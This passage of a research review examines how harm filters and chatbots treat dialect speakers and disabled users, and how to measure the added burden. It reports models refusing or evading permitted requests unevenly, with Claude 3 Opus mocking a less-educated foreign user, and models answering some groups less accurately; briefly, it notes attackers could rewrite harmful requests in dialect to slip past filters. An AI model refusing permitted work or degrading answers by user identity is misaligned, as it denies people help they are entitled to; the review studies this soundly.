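A filter might flag dialect because it has learned to associate the dialect's words with harm, or because it does badly on any text unlike its training data. To find out which, Kim and colleagues made misspelled versions of the SAE prompts:

1. They measured how far each dialect version had moved from its SAE original, using CLIP, a model that converts text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. For harmless prompts in AAE, the average was 0.69.
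2. A program then replaced, deleted or swapped random letters in the SAE prompt, adjusting the number of typos until the similarity was about the same.
3. The filters scored the misspelled prompts. The researchers repeated this with five sets of random typos and averaged the results.

If a filter reacted only to how unusual text is, typos should raise its false positive rate about as much as dialect does. The table shows the change from SAE in percentage points.

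| Variety matched | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

Typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so general unfamiliarity with the text cannot explain why the rate rose for African American English (AAE) and Chicano English.

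Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the filters in general, but the figures for LatentGuard don't support it. Typos raised its false positive rate in every comparison, and for three of the five dialects they raised it more than the dialect did. Most of LatentGuard's increase for AAE could come from unfamiliar text. Unfamiliar text may also explain part of the OpenAI result, since typos matched to Jamaican English lowered that service's true positive rate by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the dialect.

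### What this means for misspelled text

If people misspelled words the way the program did, NSFW-T would wrongly flag their harmless prompts about as often as everyone else's, and LatentGuard would flag 6% to 9% of those prompts instead of 4%. OpenAI's service would still flag almost none. All three filters would also catch fewer of their harmful prompts, probably because a typo can break up the word that a filter would have recognized. NSFW-T's catch rate would fall by up to 6.6 points. For one gory scene, NSFW-T's score was 0.77 with correct spelling and between 0.05 and 0.20 with typos.

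But random typos such as "tnasforms" and "grotgsque" are a poor stand-in for dyslexic spelling, which more often follows the sound of a word. Some of the spelling in the dialect prompts also follows sound, such as "sittin" for "sitting" and "da" for "the". A filter that has learned to link such spellings with harm might also react to dyslexic ones.

An example from Resende and colleagues shows that harm classifiers could flag dialects more often. Detoxify gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.76. Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The second sentence contains no insult and differs mainly in spelling. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

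Real-word errors are probably among the milder errors for a perplexity filter, but they could be worse for a harm classifier. If someone asking about hair dye writes "die", the classifier may well associate that word with danger.

Kim and colleagues also chose the number of typos to match the effect of each dialect, not the number of errors that people with dyslexia make. Their harmless prompts were up to 60 words long, so a filter had plenty of correctly spelled text to use. A filter could treat a short question with one badly misspelled word differently. The paired texts that would test a perplexity filter, with each error and its correction, would also test harm classifiers.

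### Dialect written by a machine

The audit's main limitation is that GPT-5.4 produced all the prompts and no speaker of any of the five dialects checked them. To test whether the dialect prompts kept their original meaning, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into SAE and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's service classified both versions the same way in 98.9% of cases, and a model trained to compare meanings rated 98.5% of the pairs as having the same content. The dialect prompts therefore probably described the same pictures as the originals.

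This check can't show whether anyone would write that way. The SAE prompts were clipped lists of photographic terms, but many of the dialect versions were chatty, with a train's lights "all glowing and stuff" and a boy on a skateboard "doing a sick jump trick". NSFW-T may have been reacting to casual English in general rather than to features of Chicano English or AAE. The typo versions can't rule this out, because adding typos to a list of photographic terms doesn't make it casual. A version in casual SAE would have been a better control.

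A model's imitation can also caricature a dialect. Real speakers might use fewer of its features when typing to an image generator, in which case the audit overstates the burden on them. They might also use words that GPT-5.4 would not produce and that a filter handles worse. Kim and colleagues say that the prompts don't represent any community.

For these reasons, the audit is good evidence that rewording a request can change a filter's decision even when the meaning stays the same. It is weaker evidence of how often the filters reject real speakers of Chicano English or AAE. The tweet studies are better evidence about real speakers because real people wrote the tweets, but nobody knows how many of the tweets were harmless. The finding about AAE is the most credible because both kinds of evidence support it, while only the audit supports the finding about Chicano English.

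### Hearing anger in AAE

Emotion classifiers, which label text as angry, joyful, sad and so on, make a similar mistake. They are used in areas such as mental health and hiring. They don't block anything themselves, but their errors would matter in any system that treats anger as a warning sign.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested several emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English (AAE). Three African American speakers of AAE labeled the emotions in that half. A larger group that included people who don't speak AAE labeled the rest.

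SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets with few or no features of African American English (AAE) and in 60% of tweets with many. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often overall, about 12% of the time, but 2.8 times as often in AAE tweets as in others. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE tweets.

The labels are unlikely to explain the difference in false alarms about anger, because the AAE speakers generally found more anger in the tweets than the other labelers did. That should have made these false alarms rarer in AAE. Swearing seems to be part of the cause. The models' judgments depended more than the AAE speakers' did on uses of "ass" as in "I divorced his ass", the same kind of phrase that Perspective had scored as toxic.

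SpanEmo's error rates are partly due to the study's design. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if the classifier gave it a score of 0.05 or more out of 1, a very low threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms for both groups and might have changed the gap between them. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only one or two people labeled each AAE tweet. Newer models may do better.

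### Wrongly blocked or left unprotected

Toxicity classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels of social media posts are the most likely to over-flag AAE. NSFW-T over-flags AAE and Chicano English, and to a lesser extent Singaporean English. LatentGuard over-flags AAE, Singaporean English and Jamaican English, but it also has trouble with typos, which suggests that unfamiliar text is part of the reason. OpenAI's service instead under-detects harm, mainly in AAE and Jamaican English. The three filters had little or no adverse effect on Indian English.

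Over-flagging blocks ordinary requests from dialect speakers. Under-detection can also harm them, because they are the people most likely to receive threats and abuse written in their dialect. If a platform relied on a service that misses more harm in Jamaican English, more of the abuse that Jamaicans write to each other would stay up. Attackers could also rewrite harmful requests in dialect to avoid detection.

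Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue that over-flagging and under-detection have the same cause, which is that classifiers judge the words of a message and not what the message does. They concede that the evidence for over-flagging comes mostly from dialects of English and the evidence for under-detection mostly from languages with little training data, so it is partly an inference that the same people suffer both. However, in their own test in eleven languages, one system had its highest rates of both errors in the same language.

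If a company made its filter more lenient toward AAE, it would wrongly reject fewer speakers but miss more of the harm aimed at them. This might be a fair correction for NSFW-T, which separates harmful from harmless prompts about as well in AAE as in SAE but flags too many of both in AAE. For Chicano English, no threshold would fully help, because the filter is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

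## Do chatbots refuse dialect speakers more often?

There is little evidence that chatbots refuse dialect speakers more often. In the most direct test, Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete 5.4% of requests introduced in African American English (AAE) and 4.5% of those introduced in standard English. The failure rate rose to between 19% and 29% when users stated their race or nationality along with their job. Even without refusing, a chatbot may serve dialect speakers badly. Amazon's shopping assistant failed to answer most product questions that left out "is", as AAE allows. Nobody seems to have tested how often chatbots refuse requests written by disabled people.

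### Filters, refusals and evasions

A chatbot can refuse a request that no harm classifier stopped, because its developers trained it to turn down certain requests. The user may see the same apology either way, but a company can change a classifier's threshold quickly, while changing the chatbot's own behavior usually takes new instructions or further training.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), who tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, called both "guardrails" because companies disclose little about how either works. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers avoid this problem, since no separate filter operates unless they install one.

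Some refusals are also less obvious than an apology. If a user asks how people cheat on tests, the chatbot may apologize and decline, or it may recommend studying hard. Neither reply answers the question, but a search for phrases like "I'm sorry" finds only the first. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the form of a refusal was the main influence on how American participants judged it. They preferred partial help, which leading models rarely offered.

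### Dialect against stated identity

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state an identity with users who only write in a dialect. The researchers took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete each in one sentence. Both models ran locally, so any refusals came from the models themselves.

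Each sentence opening was in standard English and came with one of six introductions. Three introductions were in standard English and included a short biography ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean"). The other three had no biography. One was a plain instruction in standard English, one was in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), and one was in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

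Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the sentence, out of 2,201 requests for each introduction. The researchers counted failures by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "please provide". When they checked 504 responses by hand, they found that the search had missed two or three failures and had not wrongly counted any response as a failure.

| Introduction | Evasions | Outright refusals | Share not completed |
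|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Singaporean user | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| White user | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Black user | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |

Of the 1,743 failures, 97.82% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 28.6% of requests from users who said they were Black and 20.0% of those from users who said they were white. White users received twice as many outright refusals, so a company that counted only refusals would have reached the opposite conclusion.

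### What set off the evasions?

Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models sensitive to words that name a group, and that dialect bypasses this training, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". The first claim has some support. The three biographies differ in only one word, so that word must account for the gap of eight percentage points between Black and white users. GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, showed a similar sensitivity in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). It refused 169 neutral English prompts, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili prompts. Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

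But the white biography also more than quadrupled the failure rate. No introduction gave a job without a race or nationality, so the study cannot separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of adding any biography. The prompts were half-sentences, so asking for the full prompt was also a reasonable response. Haq and Saldías reply that the half-sentences were the same for every user, so a need for context cannot explain the differences between groups. The gap is therefore an unequal burden, but this doesn't prove that safety training caused it.

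The jailbreak claim is weaker, at least for AAE. The failure rate was 28.9% with the Black biography and 5.4% with AAE, but the AAE introduction also dropped the biography. A fairer comparison is with the plain instruction, which had a failure rate of 4.5%. Gemma failed on 19 more requests with AAE than with that instruction, a difference that may be due to chance. Singlish did lower the rate. However, the researchers tested only one wording for each dialect, and another might have given a different result. They prepared the wordings with help from language models and checked them against linguists' descriptions, not with native speakers. The printed AAE line contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me a".

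The study therefore counts against the simple claim that dialect causes refusals, but it tested dialect only in the instruction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares prompts in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). In one setup, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the AAE prompts and 39% of the SAE ones. When each prompt contained both versions, it refused 11%. Prompt design therefore affected this model's refusal rate much more than dialect did.

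Further training meant to make the model fairer cut refusals to 5.5% for AAE prompts and 2.9% for SAE prompts, but the model was now almost twice as likely to refuse an AAE prompt as an SAE prompt.

### What a low refusal rate can hide

A chatbot can answer every request and still serve dialect speakers worse. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, by typing 720 questions into Amazon's mobile app. They took example questions that Amazon had published and used a program that applies linguists' grammar rules to rewrite them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typos.

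They then judged whether each response was wrong and whether it was unsure, meaning Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked information. Responses to AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English were wrong significantly more often than responses to SAE. Only Indian and Singaporean English also produced significantly more unsure responses. The problem for AAE was therefore mostly wrong answers, which give the user less warning than a request for clarification.

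Leaving out the verb "is" explained many of the errors. When a question about a particular product included it, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%). It searched for other products instead of answering, which a count of refusals would miss. The 36 questions are not independent tests because they include several versions of the same few, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

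Typos made Rufus's answers worse, especially for prompts in dialects. With typos, Singaporean English prompts still produced significantly more wrong answers than Standard American English prompts did. Rufus also missed some typos. When a prompt said "Olde TVs" instead of "OLED TVs", it described the TVs' vintage look. The audit dates from 2025, and Amazon may have fixed some of these faults since then.

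Chatbots can also answer dialect speakers in a worse tone. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, describes a 2024 test at the University of California, Berkeley, of ChatGPT's responses to varieties of English from places such as India, Ireland and Nigeria. These responses were 18% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than responses to American or British English. Haq and Saldías also found that models answered dialect users slightly more negatively, but the difference was at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a reader would hardly notice.

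A low refusal rate may mean that a chatbot is complying with requests it should refuse. Some harm classifiers catch fewer harmful requests in dialect, and chatbots could also refuse fewer of them. Haq and Saldías did not test this because their prompts were sensitive but harmless.

### Refusals that depend on a biography

Other studies give a chatbot a biography of the user, then repeat the same questions with different biographies. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used this method with 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. The table shows the share of questions each model refused.

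| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| American, highly educated | 3.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| American, little education | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, little education | 10.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Claude was the only model that refused any group much more often, and that group was foreign users with little education. One of these users, Alexei, introduced himself in broken English as a villager from Russia. Claude declined to tell him when ovulation usually occurs, though it answered the same question for others. It refused to answer another question because it was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users and under 1%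 of those to highly educated users.

The biographies both stated a background and imitated the writing that supposedly goes with it, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two. But nonstandard English alone did not seem to raise refusals. The Americans with little education included Jimmy from Texas, who wrote that his "talkin' ain't always proper", and Claude refused that group slightly less often than users with no biography. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers concede are caricatures.

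As with Rufus, refusals were only part of the problem. GPT-4 almost never refused, but like the other two models, it answered the questions about misconceptions significantly less accurately for users with little education or imperfect English.

In 2024, Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a user biography that GPT-3.5 had written. They kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so the refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The model refused 76% of requests for conservative positions from liberal users and 44% from conservative users. For liberal positions, it refused 68% of requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers 5% to 10% more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles.

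The model refused requests for forbidden information more often when users were younger, female or Asian American. These results are less certain, because refusal rates also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. The biographies of teenagers drew the fewest stock apologies, because the model tended to change the subject instead. Li and colleagues did not test dialect, which they suggest could give stronger or weaker results.

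### How much depends on the model and the prompt?

The choice of model can matter more than anything about the user. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models how various people, such as "a Black person" or "a woman", would judge a text. When the question was how offensive the text was, refusal rates ran from zero to 87%:

| Model | Refused |
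|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% |

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the person named and the wording of the prompt. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less, but Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. Naming a white person raised refusals almost as much as naming a Black person, with averages of 12.3% and 14.7% across models and tasks. This fits the Gemma 3 result, in which the white biography also raised failures sharply.

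A test's result can also depend on how it signals race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They signaled race through names, earlier conversations, direct statements or AAE, and measured the advice, not refusals. A test that used only one of these signals would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong in about a third of cases. The results for dialect agreed least with those for the other signals.

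OLMo 2, one of the open models, never guessed from AAE that a user was Black, yet its advice changed more with the dialect than the other models' advice did. Models can therefore treat dialect speakers differently because of how they write, without inferring their race. A test that only states the user's race cannot detect this, and a dialect test does not show how a model treats Black users who write in standard English.

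*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) notes that many bias tests would also miss refusals because they score only the content of answers. It found unequal refusal rates in one small model but cautions that other models may have a different gap or none.

### Writing by disabled users

None of these studies seems to have collected requests from people with dyslexia or any other disability. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues included "a physically-disabled person" among the people whose judgments the models had to predict, but this tests the effect of a label rather than of how disabled people write. The typos in the Rufus audit imitate keyboard slips, such as doubled letters and neighboring keys, rather than dyslexic spelling.

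The evasions could matter for people who stutter. If a voice assistant cuts someone off during a block, the chatbot receives an unfinished sentence, much like the openings that Gemma had to complete. The most helpful response would then be to ask for the rest, and confidently answering the fragment would be a mistake. Researchers who test chatbots on such requests would have to count evasions differently than Haq and Saldías did.

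## How can the burden on users be measured?

Researchers can measure the burden a defense adds by running the same requests from an affected group and a comparison group with the defense off and on, then comparing how much each group's results change. Distinguishing a 12% wrongful blocking rate from a 2% rate takes about 98 people per group, but the two standard collections of dysarthric speech in English have only 8 and 16 speakers with dysarthria. Error rates also don't measure the burden of repeating oneself, changing how one speaks, or giving up. Researchers have measured these burdens for whole systems through surveys and home studies, but apparently not for any single defense.

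### Subtracting the gap that was already there

Suppose a company adds a defense to its voice assistant and measures the share of requests that go wrong:

| Speakers | Defense off | Defense on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8% | 9% | +1 point |
| Dysarthric | 25% | 34% | +9 points |
| Gap | 17 points | 25 points | +8 points |

The added burden is (34 − 25) − (9 − 8) = 8 points, which statisticians call a difference of differences. Reporting only the final gap of 25 points would wrongly attribute to the defense 17 points that existed before it.

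Subtracting the difference that existed before a defense was applied can change the conclusion. *TARE* (2026) tested defenses against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. It compared poisoned image classifiers with unpoisoned twins. The defenses seemed to harm the poisoned models by 0.43 percentage points more than their twins, but the two had already differed by 0.41 points before any defense. Subtracting that left 0.02 points, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.34, which is no detectable effect.

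Percentage points and ratios can give opposite answers about which group a defense burdens more. If errors rose from 8% to 12% for typical speakers and from 25% to 31% for dysarthric speakers, the increase would be 2 points larger for dysarthric speakers, but errors would grow by half for typical speakers and by about a quarter for dysarthric speakers. A third measure is the share of previously working requests that the defense breaks, which would be 4% for typical speakers (4 of 92) and 8% for dysarthric speakers (6 of 75). This measure is useful when the baseline error rate is high, because it excludes requests that already failed. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the results.

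Both runs use the same recordings, so only the defense can explain the change within each group. The difference between the groups may still have another cause. If the dysarthric speakers had worse microphones, a denoiser might alter their audio more for that reason alone, much as recording conditions could explain the results for fake-voice detectors and stuttering. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend equal recording quality across groups in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They add that some groups have noisier surroundings or older equipment in real life, so a test with equal recording quality can miss part of what they experience.

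### How an average hides a group

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of most users' harmless requests and 12% of those from a group that makes up 5% of users. If everyone sends the same number of harmless requests, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%. The group sends 5% of the harmless requests but 24% of the wrongly blocked ones, which the low overall rate doesn't show.

If the defenses err independently, three of them in a row let through about 94% of most users' harmless requests (0.98³) and about 68% of the group's (0.88³). If all three block the same requests, the figures are 98% and 88%. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, and finding out where requires testing the whole chain.

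The people with the worst results can also have little weight in an average because they stop trying. *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023) reports a small trial of voice commands for a smart home, in which the system failed to recognize 24% of 146 utterances. It recognized nothing that one participant said, and this person quit after four utterances. Another participant, with an error rate of 53%, produced 47. Averaging the seven participants' own error rates gives about 29%, because the person who quit then counts as much as anyone else.

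Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker, partly for this reason. They also suggest that it can make sense to leave out a speaker for whom the system works much worse than for the rest of a small group. That may be reasonable in a study of regional accents, but in a study of atypical speech it could remove the person the study is about.

### Why trying again may not help

Designers often treat a wrongful rejection as a minor error because the user can try again. *Evaluation of User Perception on Biometric Fingerprint System* (2022), for instance, calls false rejections more acceptable than false acceptances on these grounds. The argument works only if failures are random. A blocking rate of 12% can arise in very different ways:

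| Cause of the 12% | Blocked on the first try | Still blocked after three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 12% chance of failing | 12% | 0.2% |
| The filter always rejects 12% of the people | 12% | 12% |

A person's voice changes little between tries, so a filter that reacts to it will probably react again. Biometrics researchers use the term "goats" for users whom a system persistently fails to recognize, as *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) explains. For typed text, a perplexity filter with a fixed threshold gives the same sentence the same score every time.

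The success rate of retries varies widely between studies. *HandProxy* (2025), a system for controlling a virtual hand by voice, carried out 92% of commands in its user study, and one more attempt fixed 85.5% of the failures. The participants were not chosen for atypical speech. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) recorded older people using Amazon's Alexa at home for a month. Their first retry fixed 107 of 238 problems (45%), and their second fixed 26 of 88 (30%). The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the lower success rate of the second retry in the Alexa study is consistent with some failures having a lasting cause.

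Researchers need several requests from each person to tell whether a defense blocks many people occasionally or the same people repeatedly, and they should report how many people it blocks repeatedly.

### What a good test would include

No published test of an input defense on disabled or dialect speakers seems to combine all of the following:

1. **Paired content.** Dysarthric and typical speakers say the same sentences. A dyslexic writer's text goes in as written and again with the spelling corrected, and a dialect speaker's request goes in beside a standard version that a speaker of the dialect has checked. Differences in topic then cannot explain the result. If two groups really do ask for different things, though, identical texts leave that out, so a sample of everyday requests is useful too.
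2. **Each defense on and off.** The recognizer, main model and thresholds stay fixed. Three defenses give eight combinations, and running all eight shows whether the defenses block the same requests or different ones.
3. **Both kinds of error.** The test counts harmless requests that a defense blocks and harmful ones that it misses. For a defense that rewrites input, it also counts requests that arrive with a changed meaning. Researchers should score stuttered speech against both intended and verbatim transcripts, since that choice can change which system looks best.
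4. **Results by severity.** An average over mild and severe dysarthria describes neither group.
5. **Real speakers.** Cloned voices, machine-written dialect and random typos are poor substitutes, although typos can show whether a filter reacts to any unfamiliar text.

Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 adults who stutter, and most reported that their stutter becomes much stronger in formal or high-pressure situations. Recordings that people make alone at home may therefore understate the trouble they would have on a call to a bank.

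Finding volunteers may be easier than expected. The same researchers found that people who stutter were very willing to donate recordings, even as developers invest in large collections of synthetic stuttering. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects and found that 75.5% would give voice samples to improve recognition and only 6.6% would not.

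### How many people does a test need?

The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.02)² ≈ 98

In the sample-size formula, the 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is there (80% power). Smaller differences require many more people. Distinguishing a 7% rate from a 2% rate takes about 266 people per group. A study that reports results for three levels of severity needs the full number at each level.

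The formula assumes that results are independent, as when each person contributes one request. Clips from one speaker are not, because they share a voice, a microphone and a room. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction for such clusters as a sliding scale, from counting a cluster as a single observation when its results are perfectly correlated to counting each result in full when they are uncorrelated.

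Suppose eight people each record 100 clips, and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.5. The 800 clips carry about as much information as 16 independent ones, and that would still be true if each person recorded 10,000 clips.

Ignoring differences between individual speakers can produce false findings of a gap between groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups that a speech recognizer served equally well, with 5,000 utterances in each. A sound method should still report a gap about 5% of the time, by chance. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between speakers, the usual method reported one 42.6% of the time. A model that accounted for variation between speakers reduced this to 5.2%.

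The problem also appeared in real recordings. Liu and colleagues compared men and women in two parts of LibriSpeech. With the usual method, men had significantly fewer errors than women in one part and significantly more in the other. Neither difference was significant once the analysis accounted for individual speakers (40 in the first part and 33 in the second).

For word error rates, Herron and colleagues calculate the number of speakers needed per group as n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ², where δ is the gap a researcher wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation between speakers in the same group. Detecting a gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 15 takes about 35 speakers per group. Recording more clips per person gives a more precise error rate for each speaker, but it cannot reduce the differences between speakers.

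The common collections of dysarthric speech are small by this standard. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the figures for TORGO and UASpeech, and *S-DiverSe* (2026), which used part of the Spanish collection NeuroVoz, gives the figures for that collection.

| Collection | People with a speech disorder or Parkinson's | Comparison speakers | Hours of speech |
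|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 8 | 7 | 13.5 |
| UASpeech | 16 | 13 | 103 |
| NeuroVoz (part) | 53 | 54 | 2.3 |

UASpeech has about 45 times as much audio as this part of NeuroVoz but less than a third as many people with a disorder. One common split puts 26,520 clips in the test set, but they come from only 16 dysarthric speakers, roughly 1,660 each. *SpeechDx* (2026) notes that most of the collection's dysarthric speakers are in the two least intelligible groups, so the 16 aren't typical.

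By Herron's formula, a study with eight speakers per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. Denoisers added a burden of 15 to 18 points on TORGO sentences, which is below that threshold. Comparing the same recordings with and without the defense may require fewer people, though, if the change is similar from person to person. A small sample can also leave out everyone a defense harms. If a filter always rejected the same 12% of people with dysarthria, there would be a 36% chance that TORGO's eight speakers included none of them.

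NeuroVoz comes closer, with 53 people per group. A test with groups of that size would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference between a 12% blocking rate and a 2% one. But its patients have Parkinson's, and not all of them necessarily have dysarthria.

An alternative is to pool collections, as *CANDOR* (2026) does with more than 20 collections of dysarthric speech, including all three in the table. To balance them, it adds healthy speakers from other sources, such as LibriSpeech and Common Voice. Pooling provides more speakers, but it brings back the problem of recording conditions because the dysarthric and healthy speakers often come from different collections. A fair test would use only the collections that recorded both groups in the same way.

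### Comparing many groups at once

A company that serves many languages and dialects will want to know the gap between the groups it serves best and worst. Sabadin and colleagues proposed a protocol for measuring this gap in October 2026 and tried it on five open systems in eleven languages. Native speakers write or check the test cases, and each harmful case has a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible. For every language, the company then reports how often its system misses harmful cases and how often it blocks harmless ones, and it presents the gap between languages as a main result.

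The obvious way to calculate the gap exaggerates it. Suppose ten languages all have a true false positive rate of 10%, and each has 100 test cases. By luck, one language might show 6% and another 15%. Subtracting the best result from the worst always picks out the luckiest and unluckiest languages. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, this produced the following average gaps, in percentage points, when every language received equal service:

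| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The bootstrap, a common way to express uncertainty, does not solve this. It recalculates the gap many times on random resamples of the data and reports the range. Because the gap is the worst result minus the best, it can't be negative, and in the simulations the range never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the range included it only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

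Sabadin and colleagues shuffle the results among the languages at random, keeping the number of cases per language fixed, and recalculate the gap between languages. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance alone would produce, and they count only the excess as evidence of unequal service. At a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per language give 80% power to detect one language whose error rate is 10 points higher than the rest. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 cases per language.

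The trial used a public set of hate speech tests. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. The harmful cases express hate without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The systems tested were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard). The table shows the shares of harmless cases flagged and harmful cases missed in three of the languages.

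| System | English, flagged | English, missed | Arabic, flagged | Arabic, missed | Hindi, flagged | Hindi, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
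| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The Hindi results show why false positives alone can mislead. The Hindi cases were in the Latin alphabet, as much informal Hindi online is, but the keyword list had its Hindi words in Devanagari script. The list matched nothing, so it had no false positives but missed every harmful case. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, and they missed the most hate in Hindi. An auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that all four systems worked best for Hindi speakers. The toxicity classifier did not have this problem, so the cause is the systems, not the language.

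The same mistake is possible with atypical speech. If a recognizer turns a dysarthric speaker's words into harmless nonsense, a harm classifier may never flag her, and its false positive rate for her would be very low even though the recognizer got her words wrong.

The shuffling also changed some conclusions. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, so the difference is real. The gap in wrongful flags was 11.2 points, but chance would have produced 11.6, so reporting it without this comparison would have wrongly suggested discrimination.

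The protocol also measures how reliably a system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, which allows comparisons that don't depend on a threshold. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99 on an equivalent measure, and 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language scored reliably lower than the native speakers. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, so the larger model was better overall but its performance was less equal across languages.

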